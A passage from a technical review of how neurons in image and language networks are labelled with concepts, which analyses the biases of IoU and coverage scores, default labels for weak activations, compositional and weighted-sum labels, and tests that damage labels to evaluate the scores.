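A looser threshold can change a neuron's label. In a made-up example, horses cover 0.5% of the pixels, brown covers 10%, and the neuron's strongest activations fall mostly on horses, many of which are brown.

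| Active share | Active pixels on horses | IoU of "horse" | Active pixels on brown | IoU of "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.025 | 15% | 0.11 |

In the middle row, the active area includes 90% of all horse pixels. It falls on horses 18 times as often as chance would predict and on brown only three times as often, but "brown" has the higher IoU. In the last row, the IoU for "horse" is at its maximum possible value. "Brown" would still score higher there even if the neuron's activity were unrelated to colour, because its IoU by chance is 0.07.

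Zhou and colleagues saw this when they varied the active share from 0.25% to 4% for the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Looser thresholds gave more labels for colours, textures and large regions. A threshold tighter than 0.5% gave fewer object labels, which they attributed to the small active area missing some objects. At loose thresholds, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both got the label "brown".

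They conclude that both units are also generally sensitive to brown, and that a tight threshold is needed to reveal anything more specific. The advice to use a tight threshold is sound, but the sensitivity to brown doesn't have to be strong. When 4% of the pixels are active, a colour that covers 9% of all pixels reaches an IoU of 0.04 if it covers only about 13% of the active ones.

La Rosa and colleagues disagree that size explains the effect of the threshold. They labelled 100 units of a ResNet18 network, first using the top 0.5% of activations and then wider ranges, up to the top half. They repeated this starting from the weakest non-zero activations. Colours did better with wider ranges and objects with narrower ones. They take this as evidence that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation.

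Once the active area is larger than a small concept, the concept's IoU can be at most *p* ÷ *a*, and this limit falls as the range widens. They argue that a wider range also increases the overlap with small concepts, whose IoU should therefore approach 1 faster than that of large ones. This would be true of detection accuracy, but it is not true of IoU.

They also point out that colours and objects have masks of similar average area but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so the number of images a concept appears in matters as well as the area of each mask. According to Zhou and colleagues, the average colour in Broden appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491. If their masks are equally large, the colour covers about 120 times as many pixels.

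Their remaining argument is better because it rules out size as the reason for the different labels. Ranges of the same width got different labels at the top and bottom of the scale, even though the active share was the same in both. Strong and weak activations do occur on different things, but this doesn't show whether the weak ones detect anything.

### Labels that fill the image

Scores that count images favour labels that fill the picture. Suppose a neuron is active at ten random spots in half of all images. A scene label such as "bedroom" then has a sample coverage of 0.50. For an object that fills 5% of the image, the chance that at least one of the ten spots touches it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, so its sample coverage is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The gap is wider in real activation maps because active pixels are usually next to each other.

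Explanation coverage also depends on how common the label is. If bedrooms make up 2% of the images, "bedroom" gets an explanation coverage of 0.02 for this random neuron. A label must be large and appear in nearly every image to score close to 1, and colours fit that description much better than scenes.

La Rosa and colleagues' results show both effects. They applied Network Dissection to ResNet18 with photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with marked scenes, objects and parts, and most of the resulting labels were scenes. The average sample coverage was 0.58 and the average explanation coverage was 0.14. They repeated the test with the Pascal dataset, where the available concepts are colours, objects and parts but not scenes. Sample coverage fell to 0.25 and explanation coverage rose to 0.32. The images also changed, so the concepts may not account for the whole difference, but both scores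 changed in the direction expected from the calculation.

Their label masking score fell from 0.62 to 0.28 in the same comparison. Masking leaves only the labelled region visible, and a scene label covers the entire image. Masking therefore hides nothing in a picture that has the label, and the neuron's response to that picture can't change. This means a high masking score doesn't show that the neuron depends on the scene.

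### Five bands of activation

La Rosa and colleagues' main experiment gives the clearest evidence that an uninformative label can have a high score. They trained a ResNet18 to recognise scenes and recorded its last layer's activations on ADE20K. They used k-means clustering to set the boundaries of the five bands for each neuron, and each label could combine up to three concepts.

The average scores were:

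| Activations used | IoU | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, one concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Top 0.5%, up to three concepts | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Band 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Band 2 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Band 3 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
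| Band 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Band 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The weakest activations have the best value in every column, but this doesn't mean they are the easiest to explain. Among their labels, La Rosa and colleagues found combinations such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" and "Black OR Blue OR Sky", with the same few labels repeated across neurons. When they ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, they got labels of this kind in all five bands. They call them default labels, because the search returns them when the activations have no pattern to match.

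The chance formula predicts this. For a random neuron, IoU rises with *p* at any threshold, so the search returns the largest label it can build. Brown is also missing from the default labels, which suggests it isn't among the most common colours. If so, Zhou and colleagues' painting and horse units probably have some real sensitivity to brown.

La Rosa and colleagues counted the default labels in 128 randomly chosen units of ResNet18 and of DenseNet161, another image classifier:

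| Share of units with a default label | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The two networks differ because the layer in ResNet18 ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its weakest activations are therefore just above zero. The layer in DenseNet161 has no ReLU, so band 1 contains strongly negative values and band 3 contains the values around zero. In both networks, the default labels and the high scores are concentrated around zero. Band 3 of DenseNet161, for example, has an IoU of 0.26, an explanation coverage of 0.99 and a sample coverage of 0.98.

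In a few bands, some units had labels that began with a default part and ended with another concept. At most 3% of units had such labels in any band of ResNet18, but the share reached 17% in band 4 of DenseNet161. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that k-means put some of the band boundaries in the wrong place.

The scores for activations near zero also vary little across neurons. In band 1 of ResNet18, IoU has a standard deviation of 0.02 around a mean of 0.27, compared with 0.05 around a mean of 0.09 in band 5. Neurons that respond to different things should have different scores, but the scores would be nearly identical if they depended mainly on the size of the band and the size of the label.

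La Rosa (2024) includes this experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, and takes the near-perfect coverage in band 1 to suggest that neurons fire in almost all images with the label and rarely in images without it. The scores don't support the claim that neurons rarely fire in images without the label. Most photographs contain some black, blue or grey, and most produce some weak activation, so both coverage scores will be close to 1 even if the colours and the activation are unrelated.

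The difference between the bands can also come from their size. In the Pascal run, activation coverage was 0.56 in band 1 and 0.57 in band 2, so the active pixels fell on the labels about equally often. IoU still dropped from 0.28 to 0.15, because detection accuracy dropped from 0.35 to 0.17. If the labels in the two bands were about the same size, band 2 contained about half as many pixels.

This makes it hard to use IoU to compare methods that look at different amounts of activation. La Rosa and colleagues' labels have an average IoU of 0.15 across the five bands, against 0.08 for three-concept labels on the top 0.5%. They acknowledge that the two weakest bands raise the average, and on the strongest band alone the IoU is 0.09. The same problem affects the choice of the number of bands. The average IoU fell to 0.09 with ten bands and 0.07 with 15, which they take as a reason to prefer five.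 But narrower bands contain fewer pixels and have lower chance levels, so their IoU would probably fall even if the labels were just as good.

The pattern holds in other networks. La Rosa and colleagues found an IoU of 0.25 in band 1 and 0.06 in band 5 for AlexNet, and 0.28 and 0.06 for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The pattern was weaker in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, at 0.16 and 0.05.

### Default labels with other lists of concepts

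If default labels depend on the size of the available concepts, they should change when the list of concepts changes. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the five-band procedure on 512 neurons of a ResNet18, using ADE20K's own labels, which don't include colours. IoU again fell, from 0.219 in the weakest band to 0.070 in the strongest. The default labels were now built around "building" when human annotators made the masks, and around "person" when a segmentation model made them. The neurons were the same in both cases, so the default label reflects the masks rather than the neurons. The change of concepts makes this result informative, although it isn't an independent replication, since both researchers also worked on the original study.

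La Rosa and Gilpin also tried several segmentation models. Their results for band 1 allow a further check:

| Source of the masks | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.352 | 0.369 | 0.219 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.327 | 0.376 | 0.212 |
| OpenSeed | 0.372 | 0.367 | 0.226 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.137 | 0.373 | 0.112 |

MasQCLIP is the only one of these models with a built-in "background" concept, and La Rosa and Gilpin attribute its different results in the lower bands to this. Pixels that it assigns to the background presumably don't count toward the other concepts, so the largest available label covers less of the data. Activation coverage drops by more than half, but detection accuracy stays at 0.37.

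These scores behave like those of a random neuron, whose activation coverage rises with the size of the label and whose detection accuracy stays at *a* for every label. The figures are consistent with a band that covers about 37% of the pixels and overlaps every label at roughly the chance rate. In band 5, detection accuracy varied more with the source of the masks, from 0.109 to 0.139.

In their paper on optimal labels, La Rosa and Gilpin report that their search algorithm can become much slower for units that end up with a default label, because many combinations of concepts score almost the same. The same explanation fits this slowdown. If only size matters, labels of similar size will have similar scores, and the algorithm can't rule many of them out early.

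### Whether weak activations encode general concepts

La Rosa and colleagues call activations with default labels "unspecialized". In their view, the neuron either doesn't recognise anything specific at that activation level or ignores the concepts there. But weak activations might carry general information, such as where an image is dark or shows sky, in which case "Black OR Blue OR Sky" would be a fair description.

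The experiment with untrained networks shows that random activations get default labels, so a default label is no evidence that a neuron has learned anything. It doesn't rule out that some neurons really do respond weakly to dark and blue areas, because those neurons would get the same labels. A better test would compare IoU in trained and untrained networks using bands of equal size, since only a real response should raise the score above the untrained level.

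La Rosa and colleagues also measured whether the network uses its weak activations. They masked one band at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed:

| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Band 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% |
| Band 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |

They conclude that the full range of activations affects the network's decisions. That seems right, and it is evidence against treating band 1 as pure noise. However, band 1 probably covers about a third of all pixels, judging by its detection accuracy, yet masking it changed fewer predictions than masking the top 0.5%. Each weak activation therefore has very little effect on average. A band can also affect predictions without representing something people have a word for.

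The best evidence that lower activations match general concepts comes from the middle activation bands. La Rosa and colleagues describe a pattern in ReLU layers they call progressive specialization. Lower activations get labels for general things such as buildings and sky, and higher ones get labels for more complex objects. One neuron responds to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rises. Lower activations also tend to surround the objects that higher ones pick out.

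Some of this could be a side effect of the method. If the higher bands contain fewer pixels, IoU will favour smaller concepts there. Enlarging the activation maps also creates part of the ring of lower activations around an object. Interpolation fills the space between a high value and a low one with intermediate values, so a strong response gets a border of weaker ones even if the neuron didn't respond to the surroundings.

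The small size of the top bands can't fully explain the specific labels that trained networks got there, because untrained networks got default labels even in the strongest band. The specific labels must therefore reflect something the neurons learned. The evidence for the middle bands is less certain, since a building label there could come from either a weak preference for buildings or the large number of building pixels.

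Looking at all bands also makes neurons seem less consistent. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. One unit had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the strongest activations, had put the figure at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. Some of the extra concepts may appear because they are large, since every band gets a label even if nothing fits it well.

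### Choosing labels by a one-sided score

All the labels in the five-band experiments came from a search for the highest IoU. La Rosa's thesis also considers searches that maximise one of the one-sided scores. When the search maximises activation coverage, La Rosa finds that it converges on default labels made of colours, which are both large and frequent. Scenes also fill the image, but each scene appears in only some of the images.

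Maximising detection accuracy had the opposite result. Averaged over the five bands, detection accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.68, but IoU fell from 0.15 to 0.01. Activation coverage fell from 0.37 to 0.01, so the winning labels covered only about 1% of the neuron's active pixels. The high accuracy comes from rare concepts scoring well by chance, and perhaps also from some real responses to small things. Detection accuracy was highest in band 1, at 0.89, where IoU and activation coverage both rounded to zero. The chance level of detection accuracy equals the size of the band, so the search starts from a higher level in the largest band.

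A label can also be too large because the list contains nothing better. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 2,048 neurons in a network trained to tell bird species apart. They compared two sources of masks: a segmentation model limited to the everyday objects in its training data, and their own method with a list that included bird species, colours and parts. For the strongest band the results were:

| Source of the masks | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
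|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.674 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Bird-specific list | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

The everyday list led to labels such as "bird" and "animal". In a collection of bird photographs, these labels apply to most places where a neuron could fire strongly, so their activation coverage is high. But they don't identify which birds or features activate the neuron. Ranking by activation coverage alone would have put these less useful labels far ahead of the more useful ones.

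Human raters were also generous to the broad labels. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in a label appeared in the highlighted regions. The everyday labels averaged 3.83 and the bird-specific ones 3.32. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that people who aren't experts find it hard to give "bird" a low score when the picture shows a bird. But when the raters judged how relevant the concepts were to telling species apart, the bird-specific labels averaged 4.30 and the everyday ones 2.59.

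## Why longer labels score higher

The default labels for weak activations, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", contained as many concepts as the search allowed. Choosing labels by IoU also gives nearly all other neurons a label longer than one word.

Network Dissection gives each neuron a single concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT to describe neurons for which one concept is too simple. The label "water OR river" covers every pixel labeled water or river, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. The score is still IoU, but it uses the area covered by the whole label instead of a single concept's area.

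Mu and Andreas labelled units in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using a list of 1,105 concepts. About 12 billion labels can be written with three of those concepts, far too many to score individually, so they used beam search, which builds labels one concept at a time. The search first scores each concept alone and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these ten with every concept in the list, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best, repeating this step up to a maximum label length. For one unit, the search went from "water", with an IoU of 0.14, to "water OR river" at 0.15 and then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" at 0.16.

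The mean IoU over the layer's 512 units was 0.059 with one concept per label and 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas take this rise as a sign that the longer labels describe behaviour that single concepts miss. La Rosa and colleagues warn that making a label longer can raise IoU artificially.

### When another concept raises IoU

A short derivation shows how little a new concept has to contribute. Write *I* for the overlap between neuron and label and *U* for their union, so that IoU = *I* ÷ *U*. A concept joined with OR adds some new overlap *i*, which is active area the old label missed, and some new extras *e*, where the neuron is silent. The new overlap doesn't enlarge the union, because the union already contains every place where the neuron is active. So:

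new IoU = (*I* + *i*) ÷ (*U* + *e*)

Adding the concept raises the IoU exactly when *i* ÷ *e*, its new overlap divided by its new extras, is greater than *I* ÷ *U*, the current IoU.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, and its label covers 100 of them along with 1,000 inactive pixels. The IoU is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05. Adding another concept to the label would cover 20 more active pixels and 300 more inactive ones. The neuron is inactive on 94% of this new area, but the IoU still rises to 120 ÷ 2,300 = 0.052. If the IoU had been 0.50, adding the same concept would have lowered it, because raising it would take more than one new active pixel for every two new inactive ones.

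At the usual threshold, a completely unrelated concept fails this test. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels, such a concept has a ratio of about 0.005, a tenth of what it needs when the IoU is 0.05. But a loosely related concept can pass, and a list of 1,105 concepts is likely to contain several of those. At looser thresholds, even unrelated concepts pass. If a band of weak activations covers a third of the pixels, an unrelated concept has a ratio of 0.5, which would raise any IoU below 0.5. That is why default labels fill all the available places.

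AND NOT reverses the rule, so removing an area raises the IoU if the area's overlap divided by its extras is *below* the current IoU.

### A unit for sports grounds

Unit 106 in the same network is an example of this rule. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049. Makinwa and colleagues report that the IoU rises to 0.121, 0.157 and finally 0.169 as the label gets longer. The last label has ten concepts. It includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings.

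The first two additions raised the IoU by 0.072, and the other seven together raised it by 0.048. This slowdown follows from the rule, because each addition that raises the IoU also raises the ratio of active to silent pixels that the next concept needs. At an IoU of 0.049, a new concept needs one active pixel for about every 20 silent ones, and at 0.157 it needs one for about every six. Mu and Andreas likewise found little gain beyond ten concepts in the image network.

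The longer label is clearly better in this case. "Bullring" would mislead anyone who relied on it, while the longer label shows that the unit responds to sports grounds in general. It is long because the list had no single concept for all of these places.

The exclusions are harder to interpret. "AND NOT railing" means only that the unit is less active on the railing pixels inside the label than on the rest of the label, not that it is inactive on railings. The unit could be active on 10% of those railing pixels, which is 20 times its average over all pixels, and removing them would still raise an IoU of 0.157.

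### A score that prefers single concepts

Shorter labels remain candidates as the search adds concepts, so allowing longer labels can't lower the highest IoU. Makinwa and colleagues therefore judged the labels by sample coverage, which they originally called "detection accuracy". This is the share of images containing the labeled region in which the neuron's active area overlaps that region.

They compared one-concept and three-concept labels for every unit in the last layer of four networks:

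| Network | Higher IoU with three concepts | Higher sample coverage with three concepts | Higher sample coverage with one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43% | 56% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45% | 54% |
| DenseNet161 | 99.95% | 43% | 56% |

The results in the IoU column were almost predetermined. The sample coverage results are mixed, with AlexNet showing the opposite pattern from the other three networks. When Makinwa and colleagues allowed labels of up to ten concepts in ResNet-18, average sample coverage generally fell as IoU rose. They conclude that their score measures a label's real value without rewarding length.

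However, sample coverage puts long labels at a disadvantage. Suppose a neuron's active area touches the first concept in eight of the ten images that contain it, and a second concept in 60 of another 100 images. The first concept alone has a sample coverage of 0.80. The combined label has 68 ÷ 110 = 0.62, although it accounts for 68 of the images that activate the neuron instead of eight. If the two concepts never share an image, joining them with OR raises sample coverage only if the new concept's sample coverage is higher than the old label's. That threshold averaged 0.58 for one-concept labels in La Rosa and colleagues' ResNet18 experiment, while the corresponding threshold for IoU is often around 0.05.

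Makinwa and colleagues' main evidence for their score is that it correlates with the network's accuracy. For each unit in ResNet-18, they measured the network's accuracy on images where the unit fires or the label is present, and again on images where both are true. They then correlated these accuracies with the label's score across units. For images where both are true, the correlation for three-concept labels was 0.49 with sample coverage and 0.12 with IoU.

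They next used sample coverage to choose the labels. At each step of the search, they took the label with the highest sample coverage among those that IoU had kept, and stopped when it no longer improved. This gave 438 of the 512 units a one-concept label, and the link with accuracy weakened. In a third version, IoU chose the labels and sample coverage only decided when to stop. That left 245 units with a single concept, and the link recovered:

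| How the labels were chosen | Correlation of sample coverage with accuracy, unit fires or label present | Same, unit fires and label present |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, by IoU | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Three concepts, by IoU | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| By sample coverage | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| By IoU, stopped by sample coverage | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Makinwa and colleagues conclude that their score is useful for evaluating labels and for stopping the search, but not for choosing labels. The table supports the last claim. Most labels in the third row have one concept, like those in the first row, but their correlations are much lower, so the difference must come from which concept is chosen. A concept that appears in only a few images can have high sample coverage even if it has little to do with most of what activates the unit.

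The case for the stopping rule is weaker. The rule does better than a fixed length of three, but plain Network Dissection does better still. By this test, it would be best to give every unit one concept, including the sports-ground unit.

Correlation with accuracy is a doubtful test of labels. Mu and Andreas used a similar test and found that IoU correlated more strongly with accuracy for longer labels. Makinwa and colleagues confirm this for IoU, but found that the correlation for sample coverage generally weakened with length. Each score therefore correlates best with accuracy at the label lengths it favours. A network that recognises bedrooms well may also have a unit that fires in most bedrooms, so "bedroom" would get a high sample coverage and a high accuracy for the same reason.

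Mu and Andreas's results on text show the problem more clearly. They studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Neurons with higher IoU tended to fire on inputs where the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Many neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the second sentence contains "nobody". These neurons are easy to label correctly, but the network makes more mistakes when they fire.

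Other scores can favour longer labels too. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) searches for the combination of ImageNet classes with the highest AUC, the chance that a random image that fits the label activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't. The best label was typically a single class when there was no minimum on the share of images it had to cover. Once there was a minimum, longer combinations improved the AUC. A single class makes up only one image in a thousand, so any minimum above that requires a broader label.

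### Neurons that respond to several things

A label may also be long because the neuron really responds to several things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units with their ten-concept labels and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the words are related, as in "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Another ten respond to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 have labels whose words look unrelated, but the images that activate them share something visible. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which aren't annotated in the dataset. The other 31% of units fire for at least some unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, as in the unit labeled "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

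These judgements are generous in two ways. People are good at finding a common thread once they have seen the pictures, and a label with an IoU of 0.05, like the one with the castle, could include a concept that rarely activates the unit.

Mu and Andreas got better evidence by editing pictures. One unit that contributes to the class "clean room" also had ice in its label, and it responds to igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake, which suggests that the odd combination is specific to this network and not a coincidence in the images. Another unit, important for the class "swimming hole", had the label for water that isn't blue. When they recoloured the water in a swimming hole blue, several networks classified the picture as "grotto". These are selected cases,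 and the edits also changed the activations of other units, but the labels did predict which edits would work.

Research on language models also supports longer descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions instead of one, and finds that individual features can encode very diverse concepts. For example, one feature in GPT-2 XL got separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this polysemanticity is one reason researchers have increasingly moved from single neurons to other units, such as directions in a layer's activation space.

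A one-word label can be as wrong as a padded one. IoU rises both when a label adds a second thing the neuron detects and when it adds something only loosely related, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### The best possible label

Beam search can also miss the label with the highest IoU, because at each step it builds only on the few unfinished labels it has kept. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the label with the highest IoU for a given list of concepts and maximum length.

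La Rosa and Gilpin write IoU as the overlap divided by the sum of the active places and the extras. They split both the overlap and the extras into places that carry exactly one concept and places that carry several. For places with one concept, simple counts give the exact effect of each connective. OR adds the places of both sides, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those of the first side. For places with several concepts, the counts don't determine how far the two sides overlap, so they compute the smallest and largest possible values.

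This gives every unfinished label a range that must contain its final IoU. If the top of one label's range is below the bottom of another's, the search can drop the first label and every label built from it. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, the search estimated ranges for about 128 million labels per unit but computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

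Beam search had missed the best label for between about 10% and 40% of the units:

| Network | Beam-search labels that weren't optimal | Mean IoU where the labels differ, beam search | Same, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These figures come from Broden, where concepts often overlap. The gains in IoU are tiny, but the labels can change a lot. In at least 73% of the cases where the two searches disagreed, they chose different concepts:

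| ResNet-18 unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

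The optimal label for unit 30 has a meaningfully higher IoU. Beam search probably missed it because "table AND dining room", or each of those two concepts alone, scored too low to be kept. For unit 41, the two labels differ by only 0.0004, which is too small a difference to conclude that the unit responds to pink mountains and not to meat. A slightly different set of pictures could easily reverse their order. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different labels can have nearly the same score, and that "optimal" refers to the search, not to how interpretable the label is.

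Two labels can make different claims and still have the same IoU. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so that part of the label is unsupported. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which restricts the exclusion to flowers, where it can be tested on the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin rightly count this as an advantage of their method, but IoU can't be used to pick the better label because both labels score the same.

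A label that fits almost every input can also have a high IoU. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's sentence network has a label with an IoU of 0.586, far above that of any image unit discussed here. The label requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes three words, "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", from the second. Nearly every pair of sentences meets these conditions, so the label's IoU is close to the share of pairs on which the neuron is active, regardless of what makes the neuron fire. Mu and Andreas mark this neuron as unclear.

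La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the highest achievable IoU would approach 1. This is a slight overstatement, because no formula can separate two pixels that have exactly the same concepts. But a long enough label could pick out many small groups of pixels that happen to be active, and would describe the dataset more than the neuron. A perfect search increases this risk because it examines more candidates and finds more that match by chance.

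### Weighted sums of concepts

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The label "3 × dog + 1 × pet" predicts the neuron's activation on a picture as three times the probability that the picture shows a dog, plus the probability that it shows a pet. This keeps the size of the activation, which AND and OR labels lose because they need a threshold. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A weighted sum can give snow a larger weight than dogs, whereas "snow OR dog" would treat them alike.

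To find the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation from all the concepts and pushes most of the weights to zero. They then build the label one concept at a time, each time trying the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and picking the one that helps most. They add it only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on pictures they did not use to fit the weights. A label can have at most ten concepts.

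The number of concepts in a label therefore varies with the neuron and the network. With human-made concept labels, the average was 4.4 concepts per neuron in ResNet-50, 7.6 in a VGG-16, and 1.5 in one vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the transformer's neurons are either clear enough to be described by one concept or too obscure to be described by any. A short label can mean that the neuron is simple or that the search stopped without finding a good description.

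On a third set of pictures, kept for the final test, the sums predicted activations much better than single concepts did. For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average correlation was 0.20 for Network Dissection and 0.34 for weighted sums of human-labelled concepts. The sums reached 0.44 when the concept probabilities came from a model that relates images to text. The lists of concepts also differed, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

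Correlation also rises with length. In a variant without the step-by-step search, going from four to five concepts in ResNet-50 raised the average correlation from 0.296 to 0.314 with human labels and from 0.355 to 0.377 with the image-text model. These gains are on new pictures, so the fifth concept must usually have captured something real about the neuron. But they are small, close to the minimum gain of 0.02 required to add a concept in the step-by-step search. A higher minimum would give shorter labels, and Oikarinen and Weng present the choice of minimum as a trade-off between simple and complete descriptions.

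They prefer sums to logical labels partly because sums are faster to find. They also object that La Rosa and colleagues' five bands can leave a reader with 15 concepts per neuron that interact in complicated ways. But a sum can't express some combinations, such as "table AND dining room", which counts a table only in a dining room. A sum adds the same amount for a table in every room.

Even these longer labels leave most of the neuron's role unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's activations in the last block of ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output. A score of 0 is equivalent to always using the neuron's average activation, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Network Dissection's labels averaged 0.02 and the best weighted sums averaged 0.07.

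## Testing scores by removing and adding labels

A label can cover too much or too little, and a useful score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng test for this in their comparison of evaluation methods. They take a label that fits a neuron and randomly change which inputs in the dataset are marked with it, removing marks in one test and adding them in the other, then check whether the score falls.

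### Two ways to damage a good label

The missing-labels test takes the marks that show which inputs contain the correct concept, deletes each one with probability one half, and recomputes the score with the same activations. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats.

The extra-labels test keeps every mark and adds new ones to randomly chosen unmarked inputs until the concept has about twice as many. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

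The earlier example shows what happens. The neuron was active on 50 of 1,000 photographs, "dog" fitted 50, and 40 photographs were in both groups. Deleting half the marks leaves about 25, with 20 of them on active photographs. Doubling the marks adds 50, nearly all of them on photographs where the neuron is silent. The average results are:

| Score for "dog" | Original marks | Half deleted | Doubled |
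|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Activation coverage can't fall when the label is added to more photographs, because every active photograph that had the label still has it. Detection accuracy stays the same on average when the label is removed from photographs at random, because the photographs that keep it are as likely to be active as before.

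### Eighteen scores in eight settings

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores in eight settings. Four settings used the final layer and a late hidden layer of image classifiers for ImageNet and for scenes. Two used units that detect features of birds, such as wing colour. The last two used the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens in the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL.

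The correct label for an output neuron is the class or token it was trained to predict. Hidden neurons have no correct label set by training, so Oikarinen and colleagues gave each one the class or broader category with the highest IoU.

They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, averaged over the settings. It also had to pass on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The averages for the real units were:

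| Score | Units whose score fell, marks removed | Units whose score fell, marks added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, label predicts neuron | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Reversed AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% |
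| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, neuron predicts label | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Only the top five scores pass. Detection accuracy's 46% is roughly what a coin toss would give, because chance decides whether the remaining marks fall on active inputs slightly more or less often than before. AUC here ranks the inputs by activation (Oikarinen and colleagues call this "inverse AUC"), and reversed AUC ranks them by the concept.

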